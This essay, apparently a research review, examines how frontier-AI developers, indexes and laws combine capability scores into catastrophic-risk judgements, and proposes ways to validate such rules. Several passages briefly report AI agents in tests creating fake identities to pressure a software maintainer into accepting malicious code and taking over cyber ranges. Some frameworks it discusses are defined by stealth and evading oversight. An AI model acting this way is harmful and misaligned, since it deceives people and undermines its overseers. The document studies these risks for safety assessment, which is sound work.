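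Several stages of an attack can also face the same defence, and counting that defence separately at each stage would make the attack look harder than it is. The paper cites the same rough figure, that about half of companies have advanced security monitoring, when it discusses running code, exploring the network and spreading through it. The team tried to avoid double counting, and its estimates for the later stages are well above 50%, so the error is probably modest.

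The four main factors can also depend on one another. If one gang makes 300 attempts a year and succeeds 10% of the time, and another makes 100 and succeeds 2% of the time, together they succeed 32 times. A model that uses their averages, 200 attempts per gang and a 6% success rate, predicts 24. More criminals might also start carrying out attacks once attacks become more likely to succeed, a link that Murray and colleagues leave out.

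In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers replies that independence is a limiting assumption. Statistical tools called copulas could represent dependence, but each would need more estimates from experts who already have too many to make, and it is unclear whether the gain would justify the extra work.

The same reply defends dividing attacks into narrow stages because experts interpret even narrow questions differently, and with broad ones they might imagine quite different attacks. The methodology paper recognises that if each expert imagines a different method at each stage, the combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. When asked about the whole attack, experts are at least all estimating the same outcome. Asking some experts about the stages and others about the whole attack would show how much this matters.

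### Costs of an attack, and estimates for biology

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for the bottleneck steps of a cyberattack. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the analysis draws on more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks, and experts identify the bottlenecks, meaning the steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

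Suppose an attack takes 20 days of work, with 12 on one step, seven on another and one on a third. An AI that halves the time for the longest step cuts the total to 14 days, so the same team can mount 43% more attacks, while halving the shortest step saves only half a day. Time adds up across steps, so this calculation does not depend on how failures at different steps are related. But it does not show whether an attack would work or how much damage it would do.

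Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because costs mix time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one unit, but they consider the two approaches complementary. The ransomware model connects them. The team derived its capacity figure of 150 attempts a year from the days of work each attempt takes, so halving the work would double that figure. But the simulated experts raised the most likely number of attempts only from 200 to 250, even for saturated AI. Their stated reason was that more attacks attract more police attention and need more infrastructure.

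For biology, Righetti (2025) starts from the performance of people using AI instead of benchmark scores. According to Murray and colleagues, he asks how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if, for example, AI increased the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. People's performance already reflects their trouble with laboratory work and with judging the model's answers. An expert who starts from a benchmark score has to guess the effect of these difficulties.

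The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is an example of such an input. The share of novices who completed all the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI than without it. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 points lower to 6 points higher, so a 10-point rise looks unlikely for the people and models tested. The other steps in Righetti's approach, such as estimating how many people would attempt an attack, still depend on judgement.

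Another option is to ask experts to estimate the final risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the views of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

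The experts combine the capabilities in their heads, so this method needs no formula, but nobody can tell which capability accounts for the fivefold rise or whether two of them matter only together. The condition also includes a written test, and high scores on written tests did not lead to clear gains in the laboratory.

### Checks against outcomes

The ransomware model has been compared with real data only once, and only roughly. It implies that each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. Assuming that 3,000 people work in the trade, the team scaled this up to $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for all ransom payments in 2024. But the calculation also assumes that everyone in the trade earns about the same, and it tests only the baseline, not the model's estimate of how much AI adds.

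Murray and colleagues had no data linking a benchmark score to a change in any factor, so they asked experts to estimate that link. They propose two ways to test the result. One is to publish predictions before an uplift study begins and compare them with its findings. The other is to look for the predicted changes in security firms' records. For example, one of their ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI saturates BountyBench, large enough for those firms to notice.

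This is the right kind of prediction because it could turn out to be wrong, but it needs a number. The simulated experts' rise from 200 to 250 attempts would be hard to detect in a trade that changes so quickly; one survey found that the average ransom payment halved between 2024 and 2025. Human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, and a rise on that scale might be detectable. Even then, it would not show which level of AI capability had caused it, because attackers would be using several generations of AI at once while defenders changed their methods. An uplift study avoids that problem, but it covers only the parts of an attack that researchers can safely stage.

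## How developers, indexes and regulators combine scores now

Developers rarely put their test results through anything as elaborate as SaferAI's models before they release a system. They compare the results in each domain with a threshold for that domain, and add safeguards if the model reaches any of them. This is already an aggregation rule, although the companies don't present it as one. If s is the model's score in a domain and t is the threshold there, the developer acts when

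max(s₁/t₁, s₂/t₂, ..., sₙ/tₙ) ≥ 1

The formula is a simplification, since real thresholds are mostly written descriptions. Under the formula, only the domain in which a model scores highest relative to its threshold counts. If every threshold is 60%, a model that scores 61% in hacking and 5% in both biology and persuasion triggers new safeguards, while a model that scores 59% in all three does not.

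The rule can go wrong even if the domains never interact, because separate risks add up. Suppose a model at a threshold has a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe in that domain. A model with a 0.9% chance in each of three unrelated domains has about a 2.7% chance per year of contributing to at least one catastrophe. That is more than twice the risk from a model with a 1.1% chance in one domain and almost none in the others, yet only the second model crosses a threshold. Any interaction between the domains would increase the first model's risk further.

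### Where three developers draw their lines

| Developer | Areas with thresholds | Example of a combination within one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Heavy reliance, extensive access, and moderate autonomy and subterfuge |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness |
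| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI self-improvement | Either of two cyber abilities is enough for the top level |

The lists differ in ways that matter for combined risk. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no threshold for cyberattack. Yet in February the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, had described an emerging consensus on such thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Anthropic says the policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that other policies and research address other concerns.

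OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers cyberattacks. But when OpenAI introduced this version, it listed long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards as research categories, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. It also removed persuasion from the framework, choosing to handle it through rules on how its models and products behave.

The agent that pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code during AISI's tests used hacking, persuasion and persistence. Of these three, OpenAI's framework has a threshold only for hacking. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation that it calls exploratory, but it covers only models that can systematically change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause harm on a severe scale. Pressure on one maintainer might fall well below that threshold and still make a cyberattack succeed.

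### A model just below every threshold

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind will deem a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's levels, even if it is just below all of them. The stated reason is that a model below these levels "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to the harmful scenarios.

This rule is reasonable if the levels cover every important path to severe harm. Google DeepMind derives them from the main foreseeable paths. The rule fails for a path that nobody foresaw, or for one that draws on two domains and needs less capability in each than the separate levels assume.

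Google DeepMind has some protection against near misses. It sets alert thresholds meant to warn before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not yet severe. It also tries to give models suitable tools and enough computing power during tests, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build. These measures make the company act earlier within a domain, but they do not combine results across domains.

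OpenAI also sets its requirements by level within each category. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models in that family High for cyber, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model's capability profile, so it at least considered the whole profile. But the framework has no higher level for a model that is High in two categories.

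Anthropic has no rule for near misses, but every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that analyses each threat separately, then assesses the overall risk and weighs it against the benefits. The overall assessment could cover combinations, but Anthropic does not specify how to reach it from the separate analyses.

### Thresholds that already combine abilities

Developers already take some combinations into account. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets as well as moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. All of these conditions must hold together, so a moderate capability counts as dangerous when the system also has enough access. The same model could meet the threshold when it helps to train its successor but not when it answers customers' questions.

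Google DeepMind's level for stealth and situational awareness similarly requires two abilities. A model must be able to discover and use details of its deployment, and it must also be able to get around basic oversight. Once a model has both abilities to a sufficient degree, Google DeepMind must periodically reassess the risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company.

For cyberattack, by contrast, OpenAI treats two abilities as alternatives. A model reaches Critical if it can use tools to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. A model that is very good at finding flaws but poor at running a campaign still gets the highest rating. This is sensible when a criminal can supply the missing planning, because multiplying the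 two scores would understate the danger.

Two companies partly avoid combining scores for AI research skills, such as coding, experiment design and judgement, by looking at the result of the research instead. Anthropic, one of the two, considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. For example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

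Google DeepMind's equivalent level applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially. The company expects such acceleration to come from systems of models integrated with people's workflows, so a test of the model alone could miss it. However, measuring the outcome may give a warning too late. A delay may be tolerable for a gradual speed-up in research, but not for a model whose biology and planning skills could together help cause an epidemic.

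### Who makes the overall judgement

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They must then share the decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

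These decisions rest on more than test scores. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations "in addition to expert assessments", the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its next model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold "with the right tools and access". Both statements concern a model together with its affordances, which a score for the model alone would not capture.

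OpenAI has also moved away from single-number scores. An earlier card for the GPT-5.6 models showed how performance changes with the amount of reasoning a model does. A rule for combining scores would need to take one point from each curve, and those points should match the amount of reasoning an attacker could afford.

Expert judgement has an advantage because a person can notice that two results are worrying together without having a formula for combining them. Anthropic's biology decisions, for example, depended partly on each model's remaining weaknesses. But outsiders cannot easily reproduce such a judgement or tell how a different group of experts would have decided. When Anthropic (2026) explained in February why Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, it admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind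 makes a similar admission in its framework, and in its report on Gemini 3 Pro it called its estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little data.

The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for a vague threshold, reliance on internal judgement and limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic's policy offers somewhat more external scrutiny, but it requires a full outside review only when the trust asks for one, or when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public Risk Report. A worrying combination of lesser capabilities would not by itself trigger a full review.

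### Reports on models, products and groups

Safety reports generally follow the same divisions as the thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses weapons and cyberattack in separate sections. The weapons section has its own threat model, tests and conclusion. This makes the evidence for one verdict easy to find, but a reader interested in an attack that needs abilities from both sections has to combine the evidence themselves.

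A report written for a model's release can also miss what the developer later builds with it. On 29 September, almost four weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card. It covers "dots", agents that run continuously and are meant to handle any kind of task. OpenAI says that dots use existing model and agent capabilities. Even if so, running continuously changes an agent's affordances, which changes how many attempts it can make and how likely it is to combine two of its permissions.

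Groups of agents get even less attention. Anderson found hardly any multi-agent evaluations in developers' published reports, though some companies now sell models for such use. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) advertises the model's multi-agent capabilities and describes two deployment modes, one of which uses a single agent. A safety score for one mode is weak evidence about the other, since the experiments with AI organisations showed that a group can behave worse than its members do alone.

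### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many scores into one number with an explicit statistical model. Its Epoch Capabilities Index places AI models and benchmarks on a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method, which applies the formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a, as before, is how sharply scores rise with capability. Software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit a whole table of published scores, which has many gaps.

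For example, suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks. An older model scores 50% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one, so the benchmarks are two units apart in difficulty. A newer model has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 50%. It must then be two units more capable than the older model, and the method predicts that it would score 88% on the easier benchmark. Enough of these overlaps can link models that have no benchmark in common.

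Epoch set the scale's arbitrary units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. Only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful, not the ratio, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

The index is good at estimating a model's likely score on an ordinary benchmark and at tracking general progress after older benchmarks have become too easy. It can do both because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Anyone can check its estimates by hiding some scores, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing the results with the hidden scores. In this limited sense, researchers already have a testable method for combining capability scores.

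It would be a poor guide to danger, however, because two models with the same value of C have the same expected score on every benchmark, even if one is much better at hacking and the other at biology. The method treats those differences as error, but they may be the most important information for a threat profile. If hacking and persuasion stop improving together, as some of SaferAI's experts suspected, a single number will be even less informative.

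The index also omits affordances, propensities, defenders and the severity of harm. Giving a model access to an office's files and email account leaves its value of C unchanged, even though the salary list could now be leaked. A rise in the index is a good reason to run more tests of whole systems, though it cannot show which attack has become possible. It can also show that progress is speeding up, which is close to what Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires.

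### What the laws require

The laws give little guidance on how to combine scores, partly because they grew out of the companies' practice, which had no method for doing so. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they reduce that risk, but it prescribes no formula. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by outcome. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it must involve one of several listed kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An attack that combined hacking with persuasion could meet this definition even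 if neither skill reached a company's threshold, but developers choose how to look for such attacks.

The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise requires published frameworks and incident reports but doesn't prescribe a rule for combining scores. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits could show whether a developer did what it promised, but if it promised to compare each domain with its own threshold, passing the audit would show nothing about risks that cross domains.

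Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must write scenarios for each systemic risk, model the pathways to harm, and estimate probability and severity. The sources of risk they must consider include access to tools and a tendency to collude with other AI systems. A company that followed these instructions carefully would have to think about combinations.

The company still chooses the method, as long as it is at least "state of the art". This is a weak requirement while nobody has validated a method. The result may be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate". Signatories must also define levels of acceptable risk in terms of capabilities and may add propensities or risk estimates, so the default is still a capability threshold.

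### Singapore's two documents

The Singapore Consensus of 2026, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts more emphasis on the whole system. Casper and Mindermann recommend that an evaluation report state which version of the system the testers used, its environment, how they drew out its abilities, what counted as success, and which assumptions connect the observed behaviour to a risk. These details would make it much easier to tell whether two scores describe the same system. For example, a hacking score from an agent with 100 million tokens and a persuasion score from a chatbot without tools describe different systems.

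The Consensus also calls for study of the risks that arise when several AI systems and people interact, but finds that audits of whole systems and organisations are uncommon. Structured methods of risk analysis, long used in nuclear safety and aircraft control, are not yet widespread in AI. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, from giving each agent only the permissions it needs to keeping groups of agents stable. It describes practice for multi-agent systems as still being researched, so it is less clear how to keep groups of agents stable than that they should be.

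*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which is more practical and is written for organisations that deploy agents. It defines a capability as something the system can do by itself with its tools, such as running code or making payments, so the term includes some affordances. A team lists the parts of its system, how they fit together and what the system can do, and looks up the known risks of each in a register. The team then rates every risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and applies controls to those that reach a minimum on both scales.

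One of their examples is a research assistant that searches the web, which has 38 possible risks. The imaginary company sets its minimums at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks and 17 controls. Prompt injection through a malicious website stays on the list because it scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. A second example, an agent that writes and deploys web apps, has 48 possible risks, of which 25 remain. The numbers of remaining risks can't be fairly compared as measures of danger, because the second company sets a lower minimum for likelihood.

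Requiring a minimum on both scales can also remove the wrong risks. The first company's rule removes a catastrophic risk rated 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, but keeps a risk rated 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Combined risks seem especially likely to be removed, since a team may rate an unfamiliar combination as improbable just because nobody has reported it. Khoo and colleagues recommend including only risks that research or real cases support, which keeps the register manageable but adds to this problem.

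The framework does list "combinatorial risks which arise from the interaction of two or more capabilities" as an example of residual risk, the risk that remains after a team has applied its controls. But it has no step for finding or rating such combinations. For the office assistant, it would prompt a team to consider the risks of reading files and of using the web, and good controls on either might well stop the leak. The team would still have to notice for itself that the two capabilities together make the leak possible.

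### For and against separate thresholds

Separate thresholds are useful in practice because people can debate them, and each refers to a harm that the public understands. A developer can state in advance which safeguards a model needs if it gives help with a biological weapon, and a critic can ask whether a particular model gives such help. A composite score of 63 would not identify a specific harm or give critics a specific claim to check, and like any average, it could hide an extreme result.

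Defenders of this approach can add that each domain leaves room for detailed analysis of chains. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the stages of the attack, the likely impact, and the bottlenecks where AI would help most. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers the whole path from design to deployment by a well-funded team working with the model.

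Most of this defence is convincing, but the clarity is easy to overstate. Words such as "moderate", "significantly" and "severe" leave a lot to interpretation, and Anthropic says it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

The critics mainly object that a list of domains misses whatever falls between them. The attack on the software maintainer and the Hugging Face break-in both support this objection. In the break-in, a shared package store connected agents that OpenAI was testing individually for hacking skill. A better threshold for hacking would not have revealed the message board. Limiting affordances, as Stix and colleagues suggest, would have been more useful in that case because it does not require predicting which skills will combine.

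Both sides can be right because they are arguing about different inferences. Reaching a threshold is a good reason to add safeguards, but staying below all of them is a much weaker reason to conclude that a system is safe, and Google DeepMind's rule relies on that second inference. A developer could keep its separate thresholds and also require a test of the whole system when a model comes close to several of them, or when a product gives it new tools.

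### What "no validated framework" means

The claim that no framework exists for combining capabilities is false if taken literally. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have thresholds that combine several conditions, the EU's code requires companies to model pathways to harm, and SaferAI's models turn benchmark results into a yearly cost. Epoch's index also makes testable predictions, but only of benchmark scores.

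No developer's framework, index or law described here supplies a validated rule for predicting, from an agent's separate capability scores and its affordances, how often the whole system would cause a particular harm. A validated rule is one that has passed a test against outcomes nobody used to build it. Khoo and colleagues leave even the validation of their individual risks and controls to future work.

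Unvalidated judgements can still be correct. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber in September. In results that AISI published in December, the model took control of the hardest range in all 11 completed runs, which is consistent with that rating. But the Critical category has no predicted success rate, so 6 successes in 11 might have seemed just as consistent with it.

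## What a model of combined risk must do and how it could be validated

A model of combined risk has to make predictions that test results could count against, and it has to describe the attack well enough for those predictions to be meaningful. Suppose OpenAI had predicted, alongside its Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, that Astra would complete a range like Zero Energy at least 80% of the time. If that were true, Astra would complete 6 or fewer of 11 runs at most about 5% of the time, so a result of 6 would have been good evidence against the prediction.

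### Requirements

1. Name a harm and a route to it. Nobody can check a claim that an agent is "dangerous", but anyone with a replica of the office can check whether it sends the salary list to a stranger.
2. Show which steps an attack requires and which steps can replace one another. Without this, an analyst cannot know whether to multiply success rates or treat them as alternatives.
3. Represent dependence between steps. Treating related steps as independent can make the result far too high or too low.
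4. Include affordances, human help and defenders. The same model poses a different risk with an email account, a skilled accomplice or an alert security team.
5. Keep likelihood, scale and severity apart. An average of one death a year could mean one death every year or 1,000 deaths once in a millennium, and a government may want to treat those very differently.
6. Carry uncertainty through to the final figure, including uncertainty about skills that the tests failed to draw out.
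7. Make predictions that can fail. As Murray and colleagues point out, a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to falsify than a forecast that it will rise tenfold.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. The attacker already has some rungs, such as money, materials or expertise. AI adds others, and the harm becomes feasible when the ladder is tall enough. Evaluators should record which bottleneck the model weakens, which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same capability also helps defenders. The comparison wrongly suggests that any resource can replace another, when more help with planning, for example, cannot make up for a missing laboratory.

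Murray and colleagues describe a standard way to account for routes that nobody has thought of, which is to include a "leak" probability that the attack succeeds in some way the model leaves out. They set the leak to zero for simplicity. If the known routes give a 5% chance of success and the leak is 2%, the total is 6.9%. Any value for the leak is a guess, including zero, which is almost certainly too low.

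Skills that tests miss can matter even more, because the tests may underestimate the model at every step. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and the model succeeds at each 30% of the time in tests, which gives it a 0.2% chance of completing the attack. If there is a one-in-five chance that the tests missed most of the model's ability and its true success rate is 90% per step, the overall chance rises to 12%. Murray and colleagues expect that if analysts explicitly included this possibility in a risk model, its estimated probability would influence the result more than any other number in the risk model.

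The requirements also conflict, because every extra step, defender or dependency adds another number to estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that the available data justify more detailed models. A reasonable compromise is to represent a few strong shared causes, such as a common defender, and leave out the weaker links.

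Jackson and colleagues also favour keeping several rough models with different assumptions and comparing their results. Weather forecasters do this and give more weight to models that have predicted well. AI risk models don't yet have a record of accurate predictions, so analysts can see where the models agree but have little basis for deciding which to trust.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers have combined data on components for half a century. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it, linking them with "and" and "or". Suppose a reactor loses cooling if its main pump and its backup both fail, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses cooling once in 10,000 times. If both pumps also depend on a power supply that fails once in 1,000 times, the reactor loses cooling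 about 11 times in 10,000, and the shared supply causes about 10 of those 11 failures. An event tree works forwards from an initial failure to its possible consequences.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large-scale use of both methods. No commercial reactor had ever had a core melt, so the study calculated the probability of one from the failure rates of parts, and got about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the intense criticism of the study's data, calculations and comparisons with other risks.

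The NRC then asked an outside group to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that its error ranges were too narrow. The study had given its final probability an uncertainty of a factor of five, although many of the inputs were based on little data.

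Shared causes were a large part of the problem. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables serving several safety systems. Redundant systems are supposed to have separate cables so that one fire cannot disable them all, but the plant had broken these separation rules. Readers would not have learned from the study that fire was an important cause of accidents.

The study also analysed the Browns Ferry fire, and made a mistake that people who model AI agents could easily repeat. Four pressure-relief valves had stopped working after five and a half hours because the shared tank that supplied them with compressed air was empty. The study instead assumed a constant failure rate based on that time, and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol. The same formula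 gives the car about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank. Ord's constant failure rate for AI agents fitted the data fairly well, but it also didn't explain why agents fail.

A complete fault tree is also impossible. Lewis and colleagues estimated that a real plant has perhaps billions of paths from a first failure to a final result. They thought analysts should instead try to show that the omitted paths add little to the risk. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show this with enough confidence for a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

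Even so, the study was useful. It identified a valve problem as the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it. It also ranked small coolant leaks, operating disturbances and human error among the important causes of accidents, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Six months after their review, all three contributed to the partial core melt at Three Mile Island.

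The study's total, one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, matched experience less well. It implied only about a 2% chance of a core melt in 400 reactor-years, roughly what US commercial plants had accumulated by then. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the company Science Applications, argued that the study's average was probably 12 times too high, which would make the accident even more surprising. One accident cannot establish a rate, but this one fits poorly with both estimates.

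### Learning from near misses

Lewis and colleagues give the example of an accident that needs three independent failures, each with a one in 100 chance, so the accident has a one in a million chance. In 10,000 trials, engineers would have a 1% chance of seeing the accident, but they would see the first failure about 100 times and the first two together about once. They can therefore learn a good deal about a rare accident from the more common failures that lead to it.

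In 1979, after the review recommended it, the NRC set up a programme to do this. Staff take each reported event and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*). Events with a probability above about one in a million generally count as precursors, and those with a probability of at least one in 1,000 count as significant. Of the 165 event reports for 2024, staff screened out 141 and analysed 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). An earlier NRC report lists 138 precursors over a decade and dates the last significant one to 2002.

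AI developers and evaluators could treat their incidents in the same way. In AISI's tests, for example, an agent created fake identities and pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused. An analyst would estimate how likely the attack was to succeed from that point. Deciding how much of the outcome was luck is the difficult part. Lewis and colleagues count a meteorite landing within a hundred yards as a near miss, because chance determines where it falls. They don't count the hundreds of cars that pass within five feet of another driver each day, because their drivers are steering. Similarly, the refusal was a working safeguard if nearly all maintainers would reject such code, but luck if most would accept it. Experiments with volunteers could show how maintainers tend to respond, which a single incident cannot.

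### Severity scores and exploitation forecasts

Computer security is a closer comparison because it involves attackers. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains two systems for rating software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it allows. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It is trained on records of past attacks, and anyone with later records can check its forecasts.

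FIRST compared the two using flaws published by October 2023.

| Flaws that a firm would fix | Share of all flaws | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixed flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS forecast of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

The severity score covers more of the exploited flaws but requires fixing more than 20 times as many flaws overall. CVSS measures severity rather than the likelihood of an attack, so this is not a defect in the score. But people often used it to decide what to fix first, and only a comparison with real attacks could show how poorly it worked for that purpose. Similarly, experts can agree on what a developer's capability threshold means without knowing how well it predicts harm.

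Neither system has a validated rule for chains. FIRST's guide to version 3.1 of CVSS lets an analyst score a chain by hand. In its example, one flaw lets an outsider run code on a computer with limited effects (CVSS score 6.3), and a second lets someone who already has access take full control (7.8). The analyst combines the ease of exploiting the first flaw with the damage from the second, and the chain scores 8.8. No average, minimum or product of the two scores gives this result. The analyst has to know that the first flaw provides the access that the second requires.

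EPSS forecasts each flaw separately. For a computer with several flaws, FIRST suggests calculating the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them. If two flaws each have a 10% chance of being exploited, and those chances are independent, the result is 19%. This calculation is right when the flaws are alternative ways in, but it does not show how likely an attacker is to use one flaw and then the other.

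### The conditions that AI lacks

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Software flaws | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable parts | Pumps and valves that change slowly | A flaw stays the same until someone fixes it | New models within months, with new tools |
| Known failure rates | Long maintenance records | Records of attacks on each flaw | Few success rates for steps within a longer attack |
| Many comparable events | Many small failures, very few core melts | Thousands of exploited flaws | Many test runs, few well-documented attacks |
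| No adapting attacker | True of most accidents | False, but new data arrive daily | False |

A model that treats every attempt as identical and independent would underestimate the chance that an attacker who adapts eventually succeeds. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a criminal whose first 100 phishing messages fail and who uses those failures to improve the next one. Defenders adapt too, so the model can also overestimate the attacker's chance.

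EPSS shows that forecasting is possible despite adaptation. It works because attacks on software are frequent enough for FIRST to notice when its forecasts go wrong and update them. Catastrophic attacks cannot provide this feedback. Jackson and colleagues call this a basic problem for the whole field, because the models are meant to prevent the events that would validate them. But researchers can use harmless attempts to test one part of such a model, the rule that predicts whether an agent can complete an attack. They can run as many of these attempts as their budget allows.

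### A test for an aggregation rule

Hacking is the obvious place to start validating such a model, because cyber ranges already let agents attempt whole attacks safely. The test would compare a forecast based on component scores with the agents' results on complete tasks.

The researchers would first give the agent the same model version, tools, safeguards and token limit in the component tests as in the complete tasks. Otherwise, a wrong forecast might only reflect a different token limit.

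They would then make three forecasts for each task. The first would use only the component scores. The second would add a map of which steps the attack requires and which can replace one another. The third would also use conditional success rates, which testers can measure by starting the agent partway through the attack with everything that successful earlier steps would have given it. If the map improves the forecasts a lot and the conditional rates add little, evaluators can skip measuring those rates.

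Before anyone runs the complete tasks, an outside body should hold the forecasts and a statement of what would count as failure. Someone who did not develop the rule should build the environments, so that nobody can choose attacks that suit it. Both the models and the environments should be new, because a rule that works for last year's models on a familiar range may have been fitted only to that range's difficulty. Some environments should also have no planted attack route, because real attackers have to find their own.

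The number of environments matters more than the number of runs in each, since repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Testing three new models ten times on each of 40 tasks would take 1,200 runs. That would cost about $200,000 at $168 per run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. Building the environments would probably cost far more. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, although researchers have also generated simpler networks automatically.

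The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better. Suppose an agent attempts each of 40 tasks once and completes 12.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 5% for every task | 0.27 |
| 30% for every task | 0.21 |
| 90% for ten tasks, of which the agent completes nine, and 10% for the other 30, of which it completes three | 0.09 |

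The forecast of 30% for every task requires only the past success rate of similar agents, with no component scores. A rule that cannot beat it is useless for this purpose. Other simple baselines are the lowest component score, the product of the scores, the previous model's results and a general measure of capability such as Epoch's index. Experienced forecasters with the same information would be a harder baseline to beat.

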